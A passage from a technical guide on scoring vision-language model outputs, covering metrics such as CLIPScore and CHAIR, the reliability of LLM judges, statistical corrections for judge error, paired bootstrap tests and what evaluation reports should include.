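Raw BERTScores also cluster near the top of the scale. A common remedy is to measure the average score *b* of unrelated sentence pairs and report (score − *b*)/(1 − *b*), which has the same form as the correction for guessing. If unrelated pairs average 0.80, a raw score of 0.90 becomes 0.50. The value of *b* depends on the language model, so papers that report BERTScore should name the model and say whether the scores are rescaled.

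### CLIPScore and CHAIR

Unlike the metrics so far, CLIPScore doesn't need references, only the image and the caption. It uses CLIP, a model trained on a very large number of captioned images to give matching images and captions similar embeddings. The score is 2.5 times the cosine between the image's embedding and the caption's, or 0 if the cosine is negative. For example, a cosine of 0.30 gives a score of 0.75. The factor of 2.5 only spreads the scores over a wider range, since cosines in practice rarely get far above 0.4.

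Because CLIPScore compares a caption directly with an image, it can give credit for true details that no annotator mentioned, such as a red ball in the photograph, which ROUGE-L can't do. CLIP is good at recognizing what a picture is about, but poor at counting, telling left from right, and identifying who is doing what to whom. CLIPScore is also poorly suited to image pairs because it compares one caption with only one image. "Remove the people from the picture" and "add people to the picture" are both likely to match the first photograph if it shows people, even though they describe opposite changes.

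CHAIR checks only for objects that a caption mentions but the image doesn't contain. It searches the caption for 80 kinds of object and their synonyms, and compares them with the objects that COCO's annotators marked in the image or named in their own captions. It reports the percentage of object mentions that are of absent objects and the percentage of captions with at least one such mention, and lower is better for both. If 100 captions mention 300 objects in total, and 24 of these mentions, spread over 18 captions, are of absent objects, the rates are 8% and 18%.

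CHAIR gives a perfect score to a caption that says only "a photograph", so it should be paired with a measure of how much of the image the caption covers. Longer captions have more chances for error, which raises the rate per caption even if the rate per object stays the same. CHAIR also misses wrong colors, wrong numbers and any object outside its list. Using it on a new set of images requires new annotations. Still, a rate of unsupported objects has a plain meaning, unlike a CIDEr score.

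### What a judge reads and returns

An LLM judge's prompt usually contains the question and some rules, along with the reference and the candidate. The question determines which differences between the reference and the candidate matter. "On the left" and "near the left edge, by the door" are the same answer to a question about where somebody stood, but may be different answers to a question about what was beside them.

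A judge that has a reference only needs to decide whether two texts give the same answer, which is called answer matching. Without a reference, it has to work out the answer itself, so its verdict can be no better than its own ability at the task. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak and colleagues, 2025) reports that answer matching comes close to human grading on text-only questions, and Piercy and colleagues cite it as grounds for using a reference.

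The best equivalent with images comes from *Beyond Entity Recognition* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026), whose benchmark has 30,000 questions that combine looking at an image with outside knowledge. Experts graded 900 randomly chosen answers and agreed with the automatic verdict, a vote of three judges, on 99% of them, with a sampling error of about 0.7 percentage points either way. However, the reference answers average only 2.9 words, and some of the sampled answers were presumably identical to the reference, so any grader would get them right. The result is therefore little evidence of how well judges grade captions.

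The rules in the prompt are part of the metric. Under Piercy and colleagues' prompt, judges should give a count that is off by one between 60 and 80 out of 100, and 80 is the cutoff for a correct answer. If the reference is three, "four people" can therefore be marked right or wrong, depending on which score in that range the judge picks. Judges must also assess whether the answer is "grounded in the video", and they must ignore harmless extra context but penalize invented details. They can't see the video, so they can only guess whether an extra detail is harmless or invented.

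### One rating or several yes-or-no questions

A rating from 0 to 100 still requires a cutoff for what counts as right, though it seems to carry more information than a verdict of right or wrong. In a typical run, Piercy and colleagues' judges rated about 80% of the answers strictly between 0 and 100, which is why the choice of cutoff changed the open-ended scores so much.

The main alternative is a checklist. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tests inferences that people make at a glance from a picture or video, such as whether a car would fit a parking space. Each of its 522 tasks has a human-written reference answer and list of criteria, with 723 criteria in all. The judge marks each criterion as met or unmet and gives a one-sentence reason. An answer counts as correct only if it meets every criterion.

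One video shows a woman who takes objects from other workers, looks at them closely and hands them back. The question is why she does this, and the reference answer is that she is inspecting the objects' quality. One answer called her an inspector but left out that she returned the objects. It met half of the criteria, so it failed. A reader can see from the criteria what the answer lacked, which a rating of 70 would not show, although failing it may seem harsh.

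Under the all-or-nothing rule, scores fall quickly as the number of criteria grows. A model that meets each criterion 80% of the time, independently, would pass 80% of tasks with one criterion but only 51% of tasks with three. The effect is limited in this benchmark because 71.5% of the tasks have a single criterion.

### Changing the judge

Piercy and colleagues had two judges, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, grade the same answers with the same prompt. The average rating differed by up to 14.7 points. After applying the cutoff of 80, accuracy differed by up to 11.9 points. Both extremes come from the video benchmark NExT-QA, where the change of judge also reordered the systems:

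| System on NExT-QA | Accuracy, Claude as judge | Accuracy, GPT as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini, direct answer | 63.2 | 54.0 |
| Deep Video Discovery | 58.6 | 48.0 |
| Gaia loop | 55.5 | 55.2 |
| Active Video Perception | 49.4 | 37.4 |

The Gaia loop ranks third with one judge and narrowly first with the other. Its score hardly changes between the two, while the others fall by 9 to 12 points with the second judge, so adding a constant to the stricter judge's scores could not make the two columns match.

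GPT isn't always the stricter judge either. On EgoSchema, the two judges gave Gemini's answers almost the same average rating, but GPT rated more of them at or above the cutoff. The judges spread their ratings differently, so applying a cutoff can give different accuracies even when the average ratings are close.

Guo and colleagues' results are much more reassuring. They regraded five models with judges from three companies: Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash. No model's score moved by more than 3.6 points, and one moved by only 1.7. Each pair of judges agreed on 96–98% of answers, with a Cohen's kappa above 0.91, and all three judges ranked the models in the same order.

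The most likely reason for the difference is the form of the question. "Does the answer say that the woman returned the objects?" leaves less room for a judge's own scoring habits than "How good is this answer, from 0 to 100?" The references probably matter too, because Guo and colleagues wrote theirs for grading, whereas Piercy and colleagues reused the text of multiple-choice options. But the two studies also used different judges and tasks, so this explanation is a guess. A fair test would give the same answers to the same judges with both kinds of prompt.

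Two judges can also rank models in the same order even when one of them scores the models almost equally. Claude Fable 5 led Claude Opus 5 by 2.3 points with Claude as judge, but by only 0.2 points with GPT as judge, a lead too small to treat as settled.

A judge may also favor answers from its own company's models. To test this, Guo and colleagues first measured how lenient each judge was overall. GPT scored answers 2.4 points lower than the other two judges did, while Claude and Gemini each scored them just over 1 point higher than the other two. After they subtracted these differences, Claude Opus 5 gave Claude Fable 5 an extra 1.1 points and its own answers 0.4 points less than expected, and GPT gave GPT-6 Astra 0.8 points less. These remaining differences are small and point in both directions, so any favoritism was too weak to detect with 522 tasks.

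Using a second judge from another company is an easy precaution. *MEMLENS* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models remember images and text from long conversations. It needs a judge for some of its questions because the right response to an unanswerable question is to decline, which a model can word in many ways. The judge is a version of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, which is also one of the models under test. GPT-5.4 mini regraded the answers, and the two judges agreed with a kappa of 0.93. The researchers also compared the judge with the consensus of three human annotators, which is the more important check because two model judges can make the same mistakes.

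### Judges that overrule the reference

Answer matching assumes that the judge treats the reference as correct. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on text-only questions in *Judging Against the Reference*. For each question, they replaced the reference with a wrong answer of the same type, such as a different person's name. They then wrote two candidate sentences, one that agreed with the original reference and one that agreed with the replacement.

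The judge graded both candidates against both references. It was told to go by the reference, so when the replacement was the reference, the right verdict for a candidate that agreed with it was "correct". Half of the right verdicts were therefore "correct" and half "incorrect". The table shows the judges' accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions, with replacements drawn at random from other questions and with plausible ones written by GPT-5.

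| Judge | Original reference (random test) | Random replacement | Original reference (plausible test) | Plausible replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0 | 36.2 | 92.0 | 78.8 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6 | 49.3 | 91.7 | 72.6 |
| Qwen-3-30B, with reasoning | 99.0 | 85.2 | 99.2 | 95.7 |
| GPT-4o | 98.5 | 49.8 | 99.1 | 77.1 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6 | 95.3 | 99.4 | 98.1 |

A judge that ignored the candidate and always answered "incorrect" would score 50%, about the same as GPT-4o's 49.8%. The most common error was rejecting a candidate that clearly agreed with the replacement.

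Lee and colleagues then chose replacements that matched what the judge believed. The accuracy gap almost disappeared, which suggests that the judges understood the instructions but favored their own knowledge. Judges had more trouble with famous replacement names than with obscure ones. Asking the judge to reason step by step, showing it examples and writing more detailed instructions did not solve the problem.

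The table suggests a narrower conclusion than the researchers' claim that this is a fundamental limitation of LLM judges. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four datasets, and Qwen-3-30B did much better in the version trained to reason. Model size alone did not help. The random replacements were also often absurd, which real answer keys rarely are. The result still matters to anyone who uses GPT-4o as a judge, as many benchmarks do, and anyone with a newer judge can repeat the test on a few dozen questions.

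With images, though, a reference can contradict common knowledge and still be correct. A benchmark may include an edited photograph of a blue banana to catch models that answer "yellow" because bananas usually are, and a judge with the same bias would reward that error. When some answers in the key are wrong, correcting them is better than letting a judge silently override them. Overriding them may bring the score closer to the truth, but the score no longer measures agreement with the key, and another judge will override different answers.

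### Should the judge see the image?

Guo and colleagues don't show their judge the image or video because they didn't want it to decide again what it shows. Instead, they wrote criteria that a judge can check against the reference alone. Their results support this choice. When tested on the same tasks, Claude Opus 5, the judge, got only 30.5% right, compared with 93.1% for people and 53.6% for the best model, GPT-6 Astra.

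One picture shows several hot-air balloons on the ground, and the question is which needs the most inflating. GPT-6 Astra picked a brown and blue one, but the reference answer is one that looks like a soccer ball. A judge model given only the text can tell at once that these are different balloons, while one that also sees the picture might repeat GPT-6 Astra's mistake and accept the answer.

Without the image, the judge can't check whether details in an answer are invented, and its rules tell it to ignore extra details unless they contradict a criterion. An answer can therefore name the right balloon, invent a crowd of spectators and still pass. This is acceptable when testing one specific inference, but not when evaluating a caption, where such errors matter.

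*Where Does the Answer Come From?* (Wang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the judge an image as well as the reference and candidate answers. Its benchmark has 122 questions about traffic, each with images from six cameras around a car. The model has to say which camera shows the evidence and then answer. If the model has chosen a camera, the judge sees the image from that camera. The judge must reject an answer that agrees with the reference if the image clearly doesn't support it.

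The aim is sensible, since a model that gives the right answer for the wrong reason may be dangerous in a car. But the strictest score already catches a wrong camera separately, because it requires both the camera and the answer to be right. When the camera is right, human annotators have checked that the view supports the reference. If the judge then rejects an answer that agrees with the reference, either the answer adds an unsupported detail or the judge has misread the image. Misreading is a real risk with questions about what a driver intends or what would happen if a car braked, because a still image can rarely settle them.

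The size of that risk is unknown. Wang and colleagues warn that the judge may add noise, but give no figure for its agreement with people. When the models received the right camera's image, their free-form scores were well below their multiple-choice scores:

| Model | Multiple choice | Free-form, with judge |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 89.3 | 73.0 |
| Gemini | 89.3 | 73.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.9 | 79.5 |
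| InternVL3 | 82.0 | 40.2 |

Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to extra errors that models make when they write freely. Lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions and correct answers wrongly rejected by the judge would also widen it, and these figures don't show how much each of the three contributes.

Whether to show a model judge the image should depend on how much of a good answer the reference covers. For a short factual answer with a sound reference, the image adds little and can mislead the judge. For a long caption, no reference covers every true detail, so a person or model has to check the caption against the image. Comparison with the reference and checking against the image can be separate steps, with one judge comparing the text with the reference and another checking the remaining claims against the image. Readers can then see at which step the model lost points.

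### Exact match first, then a vote

Most short answers don't need a judge. Ma and colleagues use a pipeline that calls one only when necessary:

1. A program compares the candidate with the reference, and marks it correct if the two strings are identical.
2. Otherwise, three judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3.6-27B) each decide whether the two mean the same.
3. The majority decides.

The first step is safe because it can only accept answers. It never rejects one for its wording, which was exact match's main fault on short answers, and it prevents judges from rejecting an answer that matches the reference exactly. With three judges, every exact match also saves three calls. Testing 21 models once on 30,000 questions produces 630,000 answers, which would require 1.89 million verdicts if the judges scored them all. At two seconds each, one after another, these would take about six weeks.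 Running them in parallel would be faster but cost the same.

The vote helps to the extent that the judges make different mistakes. If each judge were right 95% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right 99.3% of the time. If all three made the same errors, the majority would still be right 95% of the time, and the other two judges would only add cost. Ma and colleagues' judges were unanimous on 97% of the answers, which fits either very few errors or many shared ones. The experts' 99% agreement points to very few errors. All three judges were also among the models tested, but each produced the same ranking, and the researchers found no sign that any favored its own answers.

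Even this pipeline has limits. With verdicts wrong on about 1% of answers, a model's accuracy could be off by as much as a point if the errors all went one way. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 57.1% and Gemini 3 Flash 56.3%, and the judges alone could account for a gap of that size. (How to correct a score for a judge's known error rate belongs to the next section.)

### Cost, repeatability and withdrawal

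| Scorer | Cost per answer | Same score if run again? | Available in five years? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match, ROUGE-L, METEOR, CIDEr | almost nothing | yes | yes, with the code and word lists |
| BERTScore, CLIPScore | one pass through a small model | yes, apart from rounding | yes, with a saved copy of the model |
| Judge with downloadable weights | time on a large computer | nearly, with randomness turned off | yes, with a saved copy |
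| Judge run by a company | a fee for each call | often nearly, until the model changes | only if the company still offers it |

Randomness is the smallest of these problems. When Piercy and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 a second time on the NExT-QA answers, with its randomness setting at zero, the average rating did not change. Rerunning GPT-5.4 mini with its default settings changed a benchmark's average by up to 0.7 points. Changing the judge had a far larger effect.

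A company can also change a model without changing its name. Piercy and colleagues warn that such an update could shift any of their results without anyone noticing. Requesting a dated version, where the company offers one, prevents this, but the company can still withdraw that version. After that, comparing the scores of new and old models requires regrading all the old answers with a new judge, which is possible only if the researchers saved them.

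A vote of three judges is more vulnerable than a single judge because losing any one of them changes the metric. Of Ma and colleagues' three judges, only Qwen3.6-27B has weights that a laboratory can store. For a benchmark meant to last, a somewhat weaker judge with downloadable weights may be the better choice, provided that its verdicts match human verdicts nearly as well. With either kind of judge, running it on a small set of human-judged answers before each new evaluation would show whether its verdicts had changed.

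## Choosing, testing and reporting a metric

Someone with a task, a few models and a limited budget can choose a metric in six steps. The first three take about a day and need no human ratings. In the fourth, people label a sample of answers. This step costs the most, but it is the only one that shows how far to trust the metric's scores.

### Step 1: Name the error and the decision

The choice of metric should depend on which mistake would do the most harm and what decision the score will inform. If a model describes photographs to blind people, the worst mistake may be mentioning an object that isn't there. If it writes editing instructions, the worst mistake is describing the opposite edit. ROUGE-L hardly penalizes either mistake, so it is a poor main score for both tasks.

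What a metric has to get right depends on the decision it will be used for. To choose between two versions of a model, the metric only has to score the better version higher. To apply a rule such as "release the model if 90% of its answers are correct", it has to measure the actual share of correct answers. ROUGE-L can't measure that share, and a judge can do so only after a correction for its errors.

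Some decisions don't need an automatic metric. If people read 200 randomly chosen answers and find 60% of them correct, that is enough to reject a model that has to reach 90%.

### Step 2: Match the metric to the form of the answer

| Form of answer | Main score | Run alongside it | Common problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option letter | Exact match after extraction | Blind baseline, extraction rate | Guessing, weak distractors |
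| Short answer | Exact match, then a judge for the answers it rejects | Score of the most common answer | Synonyms missing from the key |
| Number | Exact match for counts, years and printed values; a tolerance for estimates | Score at a tighter tolerance | A tolerance that accepts wrong years |
| Text read from an image | ANLS for names and signs; exact match for prices, dates and codes | Plain exact match | Partial credit for a wrong digit |
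| Caption | A judge that sees the image | Rate of false objects; CIDEr between versions of one model | One false noun in a fluent sentence |
| Change description or edit request | Yes-or-no checklist: right object, right change, right direction | Stock-sentence score; ROUGE-L between versions of one model | Reversed edits |
| Long description | Separate counts of true and false claims, checked against the image | Length in words | Preference for longer text |

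A team that can't afford a judge can sometimes change the question to one with a short answer that a program can check, such as "What did the editor remove?" However, the new question no longer tests whether the model can find the change by itself.

*VHELM* uses exact match for multiple-choice letters and short answers, and a judge model, Prometheus-Vision, for free text. For harmful requests, it measures the share of replies that a classifier marks as toxic. It ranks its 22 models by mean win rate, the chance that a model beats another one picked at random on the same metric. This avoids averaging unlike metrics but ignores the size of each win. For example, two versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 81.8% and 81.9% on at most 1,000 VQAv2 questions, and this 0.1-point difference counts as much as a larger one would.

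*VHELM* doesn't separate format errors from wrong answers. IDEFICS, an open model with 80 billion parameters, scored 72.9% on POPE's yes-or-no questions but 0.1% on VQAv2. The researchers read some of the open models' outputs and found long sentences where the prompt had asked for a single option or number. The 0.1% score therefore doesn't measure what the model could see. The researchers justify using the judge by citing earlier evidence that its ratings correlate with people's, and they print examples of its mistaken ratings. They also publish every raw output, so anyone can rescore the models or check the judge.

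*VaseVQA* (Ge, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) divides its metrics more finely, across seven kinds of question about ancient Greek vases. It uses ANLS for five of them, including questions about shape and painting technique. Answers about dates get the highest of three scores, which measure whether the answer is a correctly formatted range of years, how close it is to the true range, and how much it overlaps with that range. Descriptions of the decoration are scored with BLEU@1, which is roughly precision on single words.

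Scoring a few invented answers would have exposed problems with these choices. Red-figure and black-figure are different techniques, but standard ANLS gives "black-figure" 0.58 when the correct answer is "red-figure", because the two differ by only five edits and the longer has twelve characters. The date score can reward a wrong date in the right format, which may partly explain why Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 17.95 on dates and at most 0.05 on each of the five ANLS types. Giving the same date for every vase would show how much of the 17.95 a model could get without using the image.

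The decoration scores have another problem. Ge and colleagues also ran a judge on them, and the two metrics disagree about which kind of training helps more:

| Training | BLEU@1 | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples only | 2.57 | 10.31 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 4.82 | 2.91 |
| Both | 9.82 | 14.71 |

The combined model scores highest on both metrics, but only human ratings could determine the order of the other two. The benchmark's "overall" score, 75.71 for the best model, is the plain average of the six accuracies. It leaves out decoration, the only type that calls for a description.

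### Step 3: Run a stress set

A stress set is a small collection of manually written answers whose correct ranking is obvious. Suppose a photograph shows a woman reading a newspaper on a bench, with a bicycle beside her. The reference is "a woman reads a newspaper on a bench".

| Candidate | What it tests | ROUGE-L (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| a lady is reading the paper on a park bench | correct paraphrase | 0.44 |
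| a woman reads a newspaper on a bench beside a bicycle | added true detail | 0.84 |
| a woman reads a menu on a bench | one wrong noun | 0.88 |
| a woman reads a newspaper on a bench beside a dog | added false detail | 0.84 |
| this is a picture of a person | empty stock sentence | 0.27 |

The first two candidates should each score higher than the other three, which makes six comparisons. ROUGE-L ranks only two correctly, the two against the stock sentence. Twenty photographs would give 120 comparisons, enough to reject a bad metric before anyone pays for human labels.

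The set should also include the error from step 1, such as a reversed edit or a swap of left and right. Step 1 also determines which bad answer should rank last. For blind users, for example, an empty caption is probably better than a false one.

Other answer formats need different stress sets. For option letters, the set should test the extraction program with responses such as "B", "(B)", "The answer is B", a refusal, and a sentence that happens to begin with "A". For short answers, useful cases are a synonym, a negation and a list of guesses. Tests of a judge should also include a self-praising caption of the kind that judges have overrated during training.

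A stress set shows which mistakes a metric can make, but not how often it makes them on real outputs. For example, a metric that can't detect reversed edits may still work for models that never reverse edits.

### Step 4: Have people label a sample

The sample should be random, drawn from the answers the metric will score, with the same number from each model. The labelers should see the image, but not the model's name or the metric's score. Two people should label at least part of the sample independently, because frequent disagreement means the task has no clear standard of correctness. If someone has adjusted a judge's prompt after looking at certain answers, those answers can't be in the sample. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns that the judge would look more accurate on them than it is on other answers.

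Here are invented figures for 200 answers from one model:

| | Scorer accepts | Scorer rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People call it correct | 112 | 8 | 120 |
| People call it wrong | 18 | 62 | 80 |
| Total | 130 | 70 | 200 |

The scorer matches human judgments on 174 answers (87%), with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.72. But it gives an accuracy of 65% when the true accuracy is 60%, because it wrongly accepts 18 answers and wrongly rejects only 8.

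Two rates describe these errors. Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the scorer accepts, here 112/120 or 0.933. Specificity is the share of wrong answers that it rejects, here 62/80 or 0.775. If the true accuracy is θ, the scorer accepts a share

$$\text{observed} = \theta \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-\theta)(1-\text{specificity})$$

and solving for θ gives the correction:

$$\theta = \frac{\text{observed} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1} = \frac{0.65 + 0.775 - 1}{0.933 + 0.775 - 1} = 0.60$$

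The formula necessarily gives 60% here because the two rates come from the same 200 answers. It is useful for answers that nobody has labeled. For example, if the full test has 2,000 answers and the scorer accepts 68% of them, the corrected accuracy is 64%.

With these two rates, measured accuracy is too high when true accuracy is below 77% and too low when it is above. The scorer's errors also shrink differences between models, so a true gap of 10 points appears as 7.

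The formula dates from 1978, when its inventors used it for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to judges and adds a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in the judge's sensitivity and specificity as well as in the test. For the 2,000 answers, the usual margin of error would be 2 points, but this interval's margin is about 7 points because the specificity was estimated from only 80 wrong answers.

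The 200 human labels alone had a margin of about 7 points, so the 2,000 automatic verdicts added no precision in this example. Lee and colleagues found the same problem with real judges. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two chatbot answers is better, none of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough for the corrected score to beat human labeling alone, though a judge was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

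A different correction, called prediction-powered inference, makes better use of the labels when they are a random sample of the answers being scored. It starts from the human result and adjusts it according to whether the scorer found the sample harder than the full set:

$$\theta = \text{human share in sample} + \lambda\,(\text{scorer's share overall} - \text{scorer's share in sample})$$

The weight λ is near 0 for a useless scorer and near 1 for an accurate one. In the example it is about 0.75, so the estimate is 0.60 + 0.75 × (0.68 − 0.65), or 62%, with a margin of error of about 5 percentage points.

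Lee and colleagues show that this second method is biased if the labels come from an older set with a different share of correct answers. Their own formula still works in that case, as long as sensitivity and specificity haven't changed. The second method is therefore the better choice when the labels come from a fresh random sample, and their formula is better when the labels are old.

**How many labels to collect.** Arawjo gives a formula for how many human labels a mixed design is worth:

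$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 - \rho^2\,(1 - n/N)}$$

Here *n* is the number of human labels, *N* is the number of answers the scorer has marked, and ρ is the correlation between its scores and the human labels. In the invented example ρ² is 0.53, so 200 labels and 2,000 verdicts are worth about 380 labels. If the metric's correlation with human labels were only 0.3 (ρ² = 0.09), the same 200 labels and 2,000 verdicts would be worth only 218 labels.

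*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) uses an equivalent formula to plan how many human labels a study needs. With a ρ² of 0.7 and 2,000 judged answers, 65 human labels give as precise an estimate as 200 would without the judge. Adding more judged answers has diminishing returns and cannot bring the number of human labels needed below 60. But ρ² has to be estimated from a pilot study, and an overestimate will lead to too few human labels.

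Arawjo recommends at least 30 labels for each model and never fewer than 15. Thirty may be enough for standard statistical methods to work, but it is too few to learn much about a scorer's errors. If 60% of the answers are correct, only 12 are wrong, and a specificity estimated from 12 answers could easily be off by 20 percentage points.

Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 labels bring the interval's width below 10 points, but the example is unusually favorable. The scorer accepts 30% of the answers and is known to accept 30% of wrong ones, so the corrected accuracy is zero. Because accuracy can't be negative, the interval loses its lower half. If the same scorer accepted 50% of the answers, their formula would give a width of about 21 points.

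**Choosing between two judges.** If two judges disagree on whether an answer is right or wrong, one of them must be wrong, so a human label on that answer is especially informative. In *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a study of text-only financial models, DeepSeek and Claude judged 3,000 responses and disagreed on 252. One of the researchers labeled all 252, plus 252 on which the judges agreed, without seeing any verdicts. With the two groups weighted by how common they were, DeepSeek agreed with the human on 91.4% of responses and Claude on 90.0%.

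The second group was essential because labels on the disagreements alone would have missed errors that both judges made. The published figures imply that the human overruled both judges on about 6% of the responses where they agreed. DeepSeek tended to reject answers that the human accepted, and Claude did the reverse. The researchers chose DeepSeek partly for its strictness, but a strict judge can still distort a comparison if it is stricter with one model than with another.

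**When the correction fails.** Applying one pair of error rates to several models assumes that the scorer has the same error rates on each model's answers. Suppose model B is 60% accurate, like model A, but its wrong answers are more persuasive, so the scorer's specificity on them is 0.60 instead of 0.775. The scorer accepts 72% of B's answers and 65% of A's. Correcting both with A's rates gives 70% for B and 60% for A. The correction has widened the gap from 7 points to 10, although the models are equally accurate.

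Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a far worse case with real models on text-only biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting the verdicts with the same error rates for both models put Gemma 33.0 points behind. The judge was close to useless on Gemma's answers, where its sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was only 0.09, on a scale where guessing scores 0 and a perfect judge scores 1. Prediction-powered inference with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but overestimated its lead at 14.9 points.

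Fiedler recommends reporting this number for every model and checking whether it differs between them. This check can miss problems. On mathematics questions it showed no clear difference, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind when the models were almost tied. Using separate labels for each model is safer. If the number is close to 0, no formula can correct the judge's scores.

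The correction is needed even when a judge agrees closely with people. In one of Arawjo's simulations, a judge had a kappa of 0.81 with people, yet tests on its raw scores still found a difference between equally good systems about 37% of the time. In another simulation, a judge biased toward long answers rated a plain-writing version of a system 0.08 points worse out of 25. With 15 human labels per version, the corrected result was 1.43 points better, close to the 1.5 points built into the simulation. Captions vary a lot in length, so this bias could easily distort a comparison of captioning models.

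### Step 5: Compare models on the same items

A paired bootstrap estimates how much the difference between two models' scores depends on which items happened to be in the test. In the earlier example of 200 questions, only model X was right on 14 and only model Y was right on 6.

1. Make a table with one row per question and both models' scores.
2. Subtract Y's score from X's in each row. Here, 14 rows give +1, 6 give −1 and 180 give 0, so the average is 4 points in X's favor.
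3. Draw 200 rows at random, returning each row before the next draw. Some rows will come up twice or more and others not at all. Average their differences.
4. Repeat step 3 10,000 times.
5. Sort the 10,000 averages and discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The range of the rest is the 95% interval.

The interval runs from about −0.5 to 8.5 points. It includes zero, so the test doesn't establish that X is better. The method works equally well for fractional scores such as ROUGE-L. Each draw must use the same items for both models, as *Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling* (2025) does, because a hard question then lowers both scores.

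If several questions share a video or an image, they should be drawn together as a group. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a text-only study, compared this with drawing questions individually and found that grouping made the intervals 11–27% wider.

The bootstrap is unreliable when few items differ. *Figurative and Cultural Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) instead uses McNemar's exact test when fewer than ten predictions changed. This test gives the probability that a fair coin would split the differing items at least as unevenly. For a split of 14 to 6, that probability is 11.5%. Arawjo advises against bootstrap intervals for any test with fewer than 100 items. When he drew sets of 20 items from a larger test of eight prompts, the usual 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true difference only 88% of the time.

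An interval that includes zero doesn't show that two models are equal. *Concise-9B* (2026) calls two systems equivalent within a chosen margin only if the whole 90% interval of their difference lies inside that margin. For X and Y that interval is roughly 0 to 8 points, so the test was too small to show either that they differ or that they are equivalent within 5 points.

Comparing more models makes it more likely that one will seem better than another by chance. In *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) reexamined published scores of nine models on MMLU, a text-only test of 14,042 questions. After he corrected for comparing all 36 pairs of models, three of the eight gaps between neighbors in the ranking could have been due to chance, including one of 1.3 points. Only the total scores were public, so he couldn't use a paired test, which might have confirmed some of those gaps.

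The bootstrap accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of items. If a metric favors long answers, 10,000 repetitions will still give a narrow interval around the wrong difference. For corrected judge scores, each repetition should also redraw the human-labeled answers and recompute the correction, as Fiedler does, so that the interval includes the uncertainty about the judge.

### Step 6: Report enough to repeat the scoring

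A report should state:

- the metric, the package and its version, and all settings;
- the prompt given to the models and any limit on answer length;
- the extraction rule, the share of responses it could read, and how the rest counted;
- the judge's exact version, its prompt and cutoff, the date of the run, and whether it saw the image;
- the number of references per item;
- the floor (chance, the blind baseline or a stock answer) and the human agreement score;
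- the number of human labels, how the team chose the answers, how well the labelers agreed, and the scorer's sensitivity and specificity for each model;
- the interval for each score and difference, and whether the bootstrap drew single items or groups;
- the result for each task separately, in its own unit.

Publishing the raw outputs and per-item scores is just as useful, because other people can then run a paired test, try another extraction rule, or replace a judge model that its company has withdrawn.

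Most of this fits in a short paragraph like this one, which uses the invented figures from step 4 and a few more: "Model A correctly described 62% of 2,000 edits (95% interval 57–67%). We ran the judge on December 1, 2026 without the images, and it accepted 68%. We corrected this rate using 200 randomly chosen answers labeled by two people (sensitivity 0.93, specificity 0.78). A stock sentence scored 4%, and descriptions by a second group of people scored 91%."
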